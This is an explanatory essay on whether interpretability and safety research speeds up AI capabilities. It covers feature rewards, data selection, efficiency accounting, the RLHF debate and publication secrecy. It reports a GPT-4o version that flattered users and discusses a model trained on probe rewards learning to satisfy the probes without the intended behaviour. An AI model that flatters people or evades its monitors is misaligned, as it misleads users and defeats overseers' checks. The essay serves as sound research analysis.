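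In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted the effects of preference data before training on it. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which features appeared more often in accepted answers than in rejected ones. For Llama-3.1-8B and a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how features changed over the whole dataset, and 58% for features tied to a particular kind of prompt. The method correctly predicted that the data would make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

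A developer who dislikes a prediction can remove the examples responsible or change the reward. In theory, training with a reward $r$ turns the original probability $\pi_0$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose that two answers are equally likely at first, and that one earns an extra reward of 1 only because raters like its emojis. With $\beta = 0.5$, it becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If the developer subtracts 1 whenever the emoji feature is active, the answers stay equally likely. Adding to the reward instead strengthens a trait, so developers could use the same method to improve performance.

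Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which summarises the project and covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, reports that these corrections kept most of the benchmark gains from preference training without the loss of safety. They only partly removed other faults, such as invented web links. Ai2 (2026), which had published the data and training recipes, later described the work approvingly, but nobody has yet reported an independent replication.

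There is less evidence that such methods can select data that improves general performance. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses features to pick a varied set of fine-tuning examples. It reports better models than other selection methods produced, and lower training costs. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) instead picks examples that produce internal activations similar to those for a target task. But *H-MSAE* (2026), which proposes its own selection method, notes that sophisticated methods don't always beat random selection at larger scale, and that choosing the longest answers can be a strong baseline.

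### Fine-tuning a few neurons or heads

Some researchers try to make fine-tuning more efficient by finding the parts of a model that matter for a task and training only those. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, lists several successes. One project improved a model's performance in particular languages by updating less than 1% of its parameters. Another improved language understanding by updating 0.01%, in the layers whose attention heads had the most effect.

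These percentages greatly overstate the saving in computation. Freezing almost all the weights removes only about two of the six operations per parameter and token, so the gain is at most about 1.5×, unless the trained parts are all in late layers, so the gradient calculation can stop early. The memory saving is much larger, but LoRA offers similar savings without a search for the right neurons. That search can require a lot of computation. One method in the survey starts with a short run of full fine-tuning to see which neurons change.

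Zhang and colleagues do not give model sizes for these results, and they warn that locating individual components precisely becomes prohibitively expensive above 100 billion parameters. The claims therefore provide little evidence about savings for frontier developers.

### Whether fewer hallucinations count as safety

Reducing hallucinations is hard to classify as a safety or a capabilities improvement. A model that admits uncertainty is more honest and less likely to mislead people who rely on it, so it is safer. But Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy among general capabilities, and a model that invents fewer court cases is also a better product for lawyers.

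Of the false claims that the probes caught, the model trained with feature rewards correctly withdrew 36% and replaced 22% with accurate information. Withdrawing a claim adds no knowledge, so it is mainly a gain in honesty, while replacing one makes the answer more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test compares the safety gain with changes in general benchmark scores. Those scores barely moved, so by this test the work looks mostly like safety. But the test could miss a commercial effect, since more reliable models can attract more customers, whose money pays for more training.

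Feature rewards are evidence that interpretability speeds up capabilities only if reducing hallucinations counts as a capability gain as well as a safety gain. In that case, they are one of the most direct examples of interpretability improving a model, because the method depends on reading activations. They would still be an odd example of a capabilities externality, since Goodfire reduced hallucinations on purpose and only the earlier research on probes could have had an unplanned effect.

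### Intentional design

Goodfire presents feature rewards as a first step towards a larger goal. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, argues that developers now work largely by guesswork, training a model, testing it, adjusting the data and starting again. He wants them to see what each example would teach and to choose which parts the model learns. If the examples are maths solutions written in pirate slang, a developer could have the model learn the maths without the slang.

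McGrath expects this to help with both alignment and capabilities. A sentence of feedback contains much more information than a single score, so a model that could learn directly from the sentence might need far fewer examples, though the essay includes no measurements of this.

The main objection is that training on an internal signal may ruin it as a safety check. Safety researchers hope to examine finished models with interpretability tools, much as a teacher tests students on questions they haven't seen. If training rewards a model for satisfying a probe, the model may learn to do so without adopting the behaviour the developer wanted.

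McGrath accepts that the tension is real and proposes using some tools for training and others for testing. He concedes that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together. He also cites results from feature rewards, in which the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its score just by changing its own activations. After training, responses selected using the probes were equally good whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's.

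This is encouraging, but it covers one behaviour and 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could change the result. The probes also helped less after training. Using them to choose the best of 32 responses raised the share of caught false claims that the model properly resolved from 17% to 31% for the original model, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained one. One would expect a smaller gain if the model had already learned most of what it could from the probes, so the result doesn't show that it had learned to evade them. But it also gives little assurance that the probes would detect a model that had learned to do so.

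### Training signals on the four questions

The researchers had different aims. Anthropic developed persona vectors to control unwanted traits. Riché and colleagues work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies risks from advanced AI. Goodfire wants to make AI safer and also sells tools for building models. Yang and colleagues at Meta wanted better models at lower cost.

These methods have an unusually direct link to interpretability because they use a model's internal signals in training. But they do not come from safety research alone. Researchers were already using probes in 2017 to study what the layers of a network represent.

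No one has measured a compute-equivalent gain for any of these methods, and there is little evidence that they improve general performance. The best-documented improvements are in reliability and safety. Training with feature rewards reduced a model's false claims by 10%, or by 58% with the full system, and filtering reduced harmful answers by 63%.

Developers would have lost little so far without this research. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced hallucinations about two thirds as much as the full system did, and a prompt often works about as well as a persona vector. An AI judge could find much of the harmful training data for $500, a trivial sum for a company that trains large models. Intentional design aims to let models learn from far fewer examples, which would matter much more, but that part is still a plan.

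## What field-wide measurements show

People remember individual cases because something striking happened in them, so even a long list can't show how much research aimed at understanding AI systems has contributed overall. Measuring that requires a survey of a whole field or a breakdown of all the progress over some period. Researchers have attempted both, but none separated out the effect of safety research.

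### Citations and opinions

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied how interpretability and analysis research had influenced natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They included in this research any work that mainly aims to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. Their category is close to understanding-oriented research, but it also covers some tests of model behaviour, such as datasets that reveal stereotypes, and it includes work regardless of whether the researchers cared about safety.

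One citation graph of 185,384 papers covers everything published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences in natural language processing, plus every paper that those papers cited or that cited them. In this graph, an interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from other areas of research.

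Many citations only give background, so the team also read the titles and abstracts of 556 papers. Of these, 456 came from outside interpretability and, according to the search engine Semantic Scholar, were strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of those 456 proposed new methods. Some proposed new ways to use worked examples in a prompt and cited an analysis of how such examples help.

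The other 100 papers were the 50 most cited within interpretability and the 50 most cited outside it. The second group consists mostly of papers on popular models, methods and datasets. Interpretability work had strongly influenced 22 of those 50 papers. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

The figure of a third is hard to interpret without a baseline. Proposing new methods is normal in this field, so a third could be an ordinary share or even a low one. The sample also contained only papers already known to be strongly influenced by interpretability research, so it can't show what fraction of all new methods drew on it. Many of the new methods reduced bias, which doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. Advances in pretraining and architecture were less common.

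Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in the spring of 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Most thought progress in the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Among those outside the field, 60% said it had given them research ideas. Respondents considered it least important for engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant. For work on bias, 72% called it very important.

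People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than others did. They may know the field better, or they may be judging it by its average paper while outsiders have read only the best ones. The best papers matter more in judging whether the research sped up capabilities, since one useful finding can outweigh hundreds of others.

"Slower" could mean a delay of a week or three years, and Mosbach and colleagues deliberately left "progress" undefined. Doctoral students made up 41% of the respondents, while only five respondents were full professors and one was an industry practitioner outside research. The answers therefore reflect academic research much more than the training of commercial models. The starting set also left out the large machine learning conferences and online articles such as Anthropic's, which could enter the graph only through citations. The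 set ended in 2023, before the work on KV shifting and feature rewards.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

Another way to get a total is to divide all the progress over some period among its causes. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every eight months, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this factor with known innovations. They reverted components of small models to older versions one at a time, trained several types of model at a range of sizes, and took an estimate for mixture-of-experts models from other studies. Extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical large compute budget in 2023, their total gain was 3,360×.

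Most of it came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. LSTMs were a standard choice for language modelling before Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017.

Gains multiply, so their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. The share of Chinchilla rebalancing, which means training smaller models on more data than Kaplan's rule advised, is

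$$\frac{\ln 3.7}{\ln 3{,}360} = \frac{1.31}{8.12} \approx 16\%$$

The table gives the other shares, along with what they would be if Ho and colleagues' larger total is right.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of 3,360× | Share of 22,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% | 59% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% | 13% |
| Other known innovations | 2.6× | 12% | 10% |
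| Unexplained | 6.5× | | 19% |

The largest item, the transformer, appeared four years before Anthropic first described induction heads, so safety-motivated interpretability of language models can hardly have contributed to it. The second item did not require looking inside a network, and it partly corrected a mistake by researchers whose motives included safety.

That leaves 2.6×, of which mixture-of-experts models account for about 2×. All the other tested improvements to transformers, such as better activation functions and position encodings, together account for the remaining 1.3×. With a doubling time of eight months, 1.3× equals about three months of progress, spread over many years and many innovations. The unexplained 6.5× would add almost 22 months. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small untested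 innovations, or errors in their own extrapolation.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained with nearly five orders of magnitude less compute than the 2023 budget. Within the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× at a high loss to 29× at a lower one, and the total depends on how fast that advantage keeps growing. Varying the difference between the two fitted exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The two largest items make up most of the gain throughout this range, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total.

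Much of the measured progress after 2017 also required no new ideas. Since the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, larger budgets alone increase the measured gain. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers built to the same design. These models' efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2× when compared with ordinary transformers. Some of the recent "algorithmic progress" credited to new insights may therefore be the effect of bigger budgets.

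Scale dependence could also hide a contribution, because a change that helps only very large models looks worthless in a small test. A useful finding from interpretability might therefore go unrecognised for years. The reconstruction also leaves out training after the main run, better data selection, and the benefits of more stable training. It could not have detected gains from steering or feature rewards.

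### Why separate gains can't be multiplied

Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the gains from individual improvements overstates their combined effect, so this method would also overestimate the total effect of understanding-oriented research. They measured each improvement by removing it from a modern transformer. Training took 1.87 times as much compute when they moved normalization back to its old place, after each block instead of before it, and 1.44 times as much when they went back to an older way of encoding positions. Multiplying all such factors together with the gain from replacing the LSTM gave 21.7×, but a direct comparison between the modern transformer and the LSTM gave only 7.9×.

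They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, so this comparison would overestimate the value of the modern engine. The same would happen with the gearbox and the brakes. Modern normalization may likewise be worth more in a network whose other components suit it.

For the four changes to the transformer alone, the predicted gain was 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. The size of this shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training curves instead of fitted trends gives a gain of 2.7×.

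If a developer adopted Muon, Canon layers and an attention gate, with separate gains of 1.4×, 1.4× and 1.3×, the product would be about 2.5×, or roughly five months of progress at Ho's current best guess of 10× a year. If the combined gain fell short of that product by the same proportion on a log scale as it did for the four transformer changes, it would be between 1.2× and 2.1×, or one to four months of progress. Some overlap seems likely, since changes to the same attention heads may reduce the same waste.

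### Safety scores and capability scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on safety tests measure anything other than general ability. They put 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability tests, such as MMLU, on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

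They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four models were identical, swapping the middle two models in one of them would lower the correlation to 80%. In the table, a higher score on a safety test always means a safer model.

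| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
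| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

GPQA is included among the safety tests because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests largely measure general ability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety.

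These correlations can't show that safety research makes models more capable. Larger models do better on both TruthfulQA and mathematics, but a method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score need not improve its mathematics. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to apply the method to one model and test both, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency research, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

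Their work is more useful for judging the purpose of research. They observe that people tend to treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, even if they would consider the same paper ordinary capabilities work if other researchers had written it. OpenAI's early scaling papers show how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were poor predictors of the actual correlations. For instance, two standard measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations of 20.1% and 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU. This is a reason to be cautious about the arguments safety researchers have used where evidence on speed-ups is missing.

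### Whether safety and capabilities need the same knowledge

The strong form of the worry is that controlling a network takes nearly the same knowledge as improving it. One researcher who holds this view said alignment would require understanding networks well enough to write a program by hand, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who could do that would presumably also see what is wasteful in current designs. On this view, nobody can tell in advance which findings will help safety more than capabilities.

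A more modest version of the argument is that safety research could produce better debugging tools. Programmers in other fields have detailed ones, but people who train neural networks often learn only that the loss is too high. A tool that showed what each part of a network was doing could speed up many experiments, even if it never led to a new architecture.

Other researchers reply that the overlap has to be measured, and that much interpretability work makes models less capable. Forcing a network to keep its concepts separate, or to pass information through a narrow bottleneck, can make it easier to interpret, but usually makes it worse at its task.

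The evidence supports a partial overlap between what helps safety research and what improves capabilities. The same explanation of induction heads served both safety research and the design of new architectures. But the knowledge behind the larger savings was often of little use for checking a model's behaviour. The Chinchilla rule relates only size, data and loss, and μP describes how numbers inside a network grow with its width, regardless of what the network has learned. Neither would help detect whether a model is deceptive. Some safety work also had little effect on capabilities, as when Goodfire's probes reduced false claims but barely changed scores on most general benchmarks.

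These measurements count against assuming that every current finding helps safety and capabilities equally. They don't refute the strong version of the argument, which is about a level of understanding that nobody has reached.

### How empty the public record is

In 2023, a safety researcher said that interpretability had not made any leading model more accurate, and challenged critics to name a counterexample. Critics named Hyena. But even *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the post that cited H3 and Hyena as a warning, predicted that the two would "probably not shorten AI timelines much".

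*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a longer list. It begins in 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method of explaining a network's outputs to find an image classifier that set a record on ImageNet. The list also includes H3, the study of attention sinks, and work on position encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is in a text. Researchers studied why the original encodings failed on long texts and developed better ones.

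Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 1.44 for position encoding gives an idea of how much that last item helps. However, they used sequences of only 128 tokens and expect the gain to depend on length, so it could be quite different for the long texts Potts has in mind.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis by engineers who want a better model, and argues that all major innovations depend on extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. By this definition, there are many examples of interpretability improving models, but most of the people who did the work were not working on safety. If only safety-motivated work counts, the best-documented case is still induction heads, and the gains that can be traced to them are small. Potts himself thinks the field needs "some more concrete wins" in improving models.

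A short record is also limited evidence about the future. It rules out frequent large speed-ups but not rare ones, and a few findings may account for most of the effect. Suppose that 100 important interpretability findings had led to no major speed-up. The true rate could still be as high as 3% per finding, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. If the rate were 3%, the next 100 findings would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one major speed-up.

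### Gains that companies keep secret

Companies may also have used interpretability without telling anyone. They have become more secretive. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, a change it says the Financial Times first reported in April 2025. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

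A six-month embargo only delays findings, but DeepMind researchers often also have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing, so some findings may never appear. Companies also have more reason to hide an interpretability finding that leads to a better model than one that only helps with safety, so the published record probably understates interpretability's contribution to capabilities.

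AI companies have the same reason to hide gains from trial and error, better data and faster code as they do to hide gains from interpretability. Secrecy would make published work understate interpretability's share of progress only if companies hid its contributions more often than the others. Outsiders can't check whether they do. Some observers suspect that Anthropic's interpretability team feels pressure to help with capabilities, while others think it chooses its research freely, but neither group has offered direct evidence.

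In principle, comparing total progress with the progress that known innovations explain could reveal gains from secret methods. Ho and colleagues inferred their 22,000× from how well models performed, so it would include the effect of any secret methods in those models. Such methods could account for some of the unexplained 6.5×. But the explained part ranges from 485× to 35,860×, so the unexplained factor could be as high as 45× or could disappear. According to a critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the 22,000× may be about ten times too high, which would also remove the gap. The comparison also ends in 2023 and omits models whose developers did not disclose their size and data.

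Anyone can inspect the architecture of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, one of the secretive companies. Its learned attention sinks closely resemble an idea that Evan Miller had published two years earlier. This is only weak evidence against a large store of secret designs, because OpenAI had little reason to put its best designs into a model it was giving away, and an architecture reveals almost nothing about how a company trained the model.

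### Whether interpretability is still too weak

The record may also be short because interpretability has not yet been good enough to help anyone much. Researchers who take this view don't find the record reassuring, because they expect the side effects to grow as soon as the tools become useful for safety.

Potts's account of the safety side fits this explanation. He is optimistic about the long run, but in 2025 he thought that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. He thought most gains in safety had come from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. People noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. As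 far as is publicly known, neither noticing the problem nor fixing it required finding a circuit inside the model.

If the record is short mainly because the tools are weak, better tools should produce larger gains in both safety and capabilities. They should mainly improve safety if the two kinds of knowledge are largely separate. The first useful results have been closer to the second pattern. For example, filtering training data with a probe made one model much less harmful but not notably more capable.

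These are only a handful of results, from researchers who chose to work on safety problems. Using the same tools to look for data that improves a model's mathematics might produce the opposite pattern. The test will become more informative when developers routinely use interpretability for both safety and capabilities.

### An attempted counterfactual for RLHF

Researchers have tried to estimate how many days or weeks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took off the time to advanced AI. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop RLHF, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. No one has published a comparable estimate for interpretability.

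In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in RLHF research between 2017 and 2020. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also thought others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

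One critic thought the effect was much larger, because ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but the two were using different totals for AI investment. The critic was counting all AI spending, some $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the increase was 2 to 5%. Christiano found that increase plausible and estimated that it would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks.

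The critic argued that this money was three to five times as effective as average AI spending, because more of it went directly towards advanced general systems. After including a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more, the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano had estimated one to four weeks for the whole release.

They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. The critic said RLHF accounted for at least half of it. Christiano thought that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built on a strong model that the public had not yet noticed. He pointed to comparisons in which an OpenAI model trained with RLHF was only modestly better than one trained without it.

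The critic replied by citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved so erratically that the critic called it economically unviable. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another participant blamed poor training data, since older models without RLHF had not shown the same faults. The comparison could not settle the question because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

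Christiano raised a more general objection to large estimates. If people credit ChatGPT, GPT-3, better chips and Google's decisions with huge separate effects on investment, the effects soon add up to more than investment actually varies. He later noted that the limit is looser than it sounds, because variances add up, not effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, then 100 independent causes could each have an effect of $10 billion, since

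$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

The estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of 2 to 16, even though it was a single product with a known release date and a visible effect on the market. An estimate for interpretability would be harder to make, because its effects are spread over many small design changes. The estimate would probably also be lower, since no successful product is known to depend on interpretability the way ChatGPT may have depended on RLHF.

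RLHF may have sped up AI mainly by attracting money and competitors, an effect that a reconstruction of training efficiency would not measure at all. Interpretability could have a similar indirect effect if it made models reliable enough to sell to more customers, although there is little sign of this so far.

One participant in these debates roughly estimated the effect of safety research as a whole from the number of people involved. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or under four days a year. Adding the same number of people to capabilities work would speed up progress by only perhaps 3%, because researchers in a crowded field get in each other's way and compute limits what they can do. This is a guess about typical research, and a single exceptional finding could make it badly wrong.

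## Whether to publish

Researchers who learn something new about neural networks have to decide who may see it, usually long before anyone can tell whether it will speed up AI progress. They can publish it immediately, delay publication, share it only with people they trust, or keep it secret.

Researchers who publish can also choose how widely to share their work. In 2023, two safety researchers ranked the usual channels by how many people they reach. A private document goes to a few colleagues, and a post on an alignment forum goes mostly to people who care about safety. A public preprint or conference paper reaches a larger audience, most of whom work on making models better. The ranking is rough, because a post can spread unexpectedly. One forum post about how a small network learns arithmetic became widely known among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

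### Comparing the benefits to alignment and to capabilities

The same two researchers concluded that no single rule fits all interpretability research, and that the decision to publish depends mainly on how much a result helps alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) compared with how much it helps capabilities. They recommended showing results that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

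Interpretability research could help capabilities in three ways. A finding might improve a model directly, or give someone else an idea for a new design, as induction heads did for the designers of H3. Interpretability tools could also speed up experiments by making models easier to debug.

They think foundational insights carry the most risk, because they can change how developers design and train models. Detection methods, such as probes, carry less, and one more example of a known kind of circuit carries very little. This ranking fits μP and Goodfire's probes. Induction heads would have been harder to place, because they were at first known only as a circuit in some very small transformers.

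Researchers have two reasons to be cautious about publishing. They can publish a withheld finding later, but they can't take back one that is already on the internet. And since a few findings may account for most of the effect on capabilities, a run of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Publication can also weaken safety tests without making any model more capable, because developers may train models against a published test and future models may read about it. The two researchers therefore suggested keeping some tests unpublished.

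### Closing the field later

The best-known case for secrecy is *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) by Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Soares supports interpretability research and did not ask the field to stop publishing immediately. He guessed that it was not yet near any insight that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected a successful field to come across serious capability gains before it had made AI safe, and he wanted researchers to start working in private before they reached those gains.

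He proposed a network of people in different organisations who would share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important for people who work directly on capabilities to stop publishing.

The proposal depends on researchers noticing in time that they are getting close. The record so far gives them little guidance, since a lack of speed-ups could mean that interpretability is harmless or that it is still too weak to matter. One reader of Soares's post reported an argument for expecting more speed-ups, which is that trial and error gets more expensive as models do, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas. But AI agents have since made trial and error much easier, at least on small models.

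A trusted network also has to decide whether to include the companies that train the strongest models. They need the findings to make those models safer, but they are also best placed to use the findings to improve capabilities. In 2023, another writer illustrated the problem with an imaginary laboratory that can't make anyone else's models safer because it never releases anything. Once it shares its work with the leading companies, they can use it to build stronger models. When someone asked a supporter of closed research how sharing would work beyond a single organisation, they had no good answer.

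Large groups are also bad at keeping secrets. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which an AI safety company wrote for its own staff, includes a simple calculation. If each person keeps all the secrets with probability $q$, and people leak independently, the probability that a group of 30 keeps them is $q^{30}$:

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
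| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

### What secrecy costs

Soares acknowledged that secrecy slows research. A reply to his post argued that people underestimate this slowdown because they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it is also a set of tools, those tools will improve as other software does, when thousands of users report faults, correct the documentation and add small features. PyTorch, a library many researchers use to train networks, became good this way. A secret tool would have far fewer users to improve it.

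Secrecy also removes outside checks, which interpretability needs because its explanations are often wrong or incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three attempts to explain how small networks learn a type of algebra problem. One team published an explanation in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and offered a broader account. If the first team had kept its work private, it might still believe its original explanation.

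Researchers who can't publish find it harder to get jobs and grants, and newcomers can't build on work they never see. A leading interpretability researcher argued in 2023 that the field needed to be large and so had to accept academics excited about capabilities. He opposed secrecy and thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse people. But he thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without teaching anyone much about how models work.

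Another researcher answered that attention can do harm, because capabilities researchers give the most prestige to whatever helps them most, and a field that seeks their approval will drift towards their goals. This researcher admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought that publishing it had probably been harmful. The first researcher thought the work had done a lot of good by drawing people into interpretability. The second replied that it had also inspired the Hyena architecture, and suggested recruiting people through invitation-only workshops.

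Hyena is weak evidence of harm because it did not become the basis of a leading model. But the recruits are easier to observe than their effect on safety, so neither side could show that the effect it emphasizes was larger.

Secrecy among cautious researchers may also change who leads AI development. One reader of Soares's post pointed out that the researchers most willing to withhold their findings are those who worry most about alignment. If only they withhold them, people who expect alignment to take care of itself will build the fastest-improving systems.

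### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows which quantities matter most. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that powerful AI is $T$ months away and that safety researchers do one unit of useful work per month. A finding reaches a fraction $b$ of them. After $L$ months of learning how to use it, their work becomes more productive by a fraction $g$. There is also a probability $p$ that developers use the finding to bring powerful AI forward by $m$ months, which removes $m$ months of safety work. The net effect, in months of safety work, is roughly

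$$b\,g\,(T - L) - p\,m$$

Suppose $g$ is 1%, $L$ is 12 months and $m$ is 2 months. Open publication reaches everyone and gives developers a 10% chance of using the finding. Sharing it only with a trusted group reaches half of the safety researchers and, because of leaks, still gives developers a 2% chance of using it. With five years left, open publication gains 0.01 × (60 − 12) = 0.48 months and loses 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 months.

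| Option | Net effect with 60 months left | Net effect with 24 months left |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +0.28 | −0.08 |
| Publish after 12 months | +0.16 | −0.20 |
| Share with a trusted group | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The best choice depends on how far away powerful AI is, because the benefit to safety builds up each month, while developers need to adopt a speed-up only once. With these numbers, open publication is best if powerful AI is more than 44 months away, sharing only with a trusted group is best between 20 and 44 months, and withholding is best between 12 and 20.

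Delaying publication is a poor choice in this example because it shortens the benefit without reducing the harm. If developers adopt the method a year later but before powerful AI arrives, powerful AI still arrives two months early. Delay is better than immediate publication only if the chance of a speed-up falls below 4% in the meantime. That could happen if somebody else publishes the method first, because the original paper would then add nothing for developers. A delay also gives researchers time to discover that a finding is dangerous and decide against publishing it.

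Other changes to the numbers matter just as much. If the possible speed-up were six months instead of two, open publication would have a net effect of −0.12 even with five years left. Adding a 1% chance of a two-year speed-up would reduce the net effect by another 0.24 months, more than the original 10% chance of a two-month speed-up does. The result can therefore depend mostly on rare, very important findings.

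The reader who compared interpretability tools to PyTorch proposed a much larger trade. This reader would prefer a world five years from now with capabilities six months further along and good tools in general use to one with a six-month delay and no tools. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in five years, safety researchers would have 54 months instead of 60, so the tools would have to make them at least 11% more productive throughout to make up for the lost time. If it would otherwise arrive in two years, they would have 18 months instead of 24, and the tools would have to make them at least 33% more productive.

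The savings a published finding brings developers can at least be converted into months, but no comparable measure exists for how much it helps safety researchers. People can therefore agree about every measured speed-up and still disagree about whether to publish.

### MIRI and Conjecture

MIRI adopted the strictest well-known publication policy in 2018, when it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Its research at the time aimed to find concepts clear enough to state the alignment problem precisely.

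MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, by Soares, explains the concern with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates a guaranteed lower and upper bound for each result. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so anyone who discovered it could safely publish it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI could not predict which of the two its own results would resemble, and expected that finding out could take years.

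MIRI thought this risk mattered less if powerful AI was near, because developers would have little time to turn an abstract theory into better models. In the invented example, $p$ would fall as $T$ fell. So when time is short, a trick that developers can use in their next training run is a greater concern than a deep theory.

MIRI also claimed that secrecy helped its researchers think. They had been avoiding some ideas because they worried about the consequences of sharing them, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. The only evidence for this is the researchers' own account. MIRI conceded that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems and called this a real drawback.

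Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed MIRI's nondisclosure policy partly because it would provide data on the effects of withholding research, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The policy has provided little such data, since outsiders can't judge research they haven't seen. By 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications its main focus.

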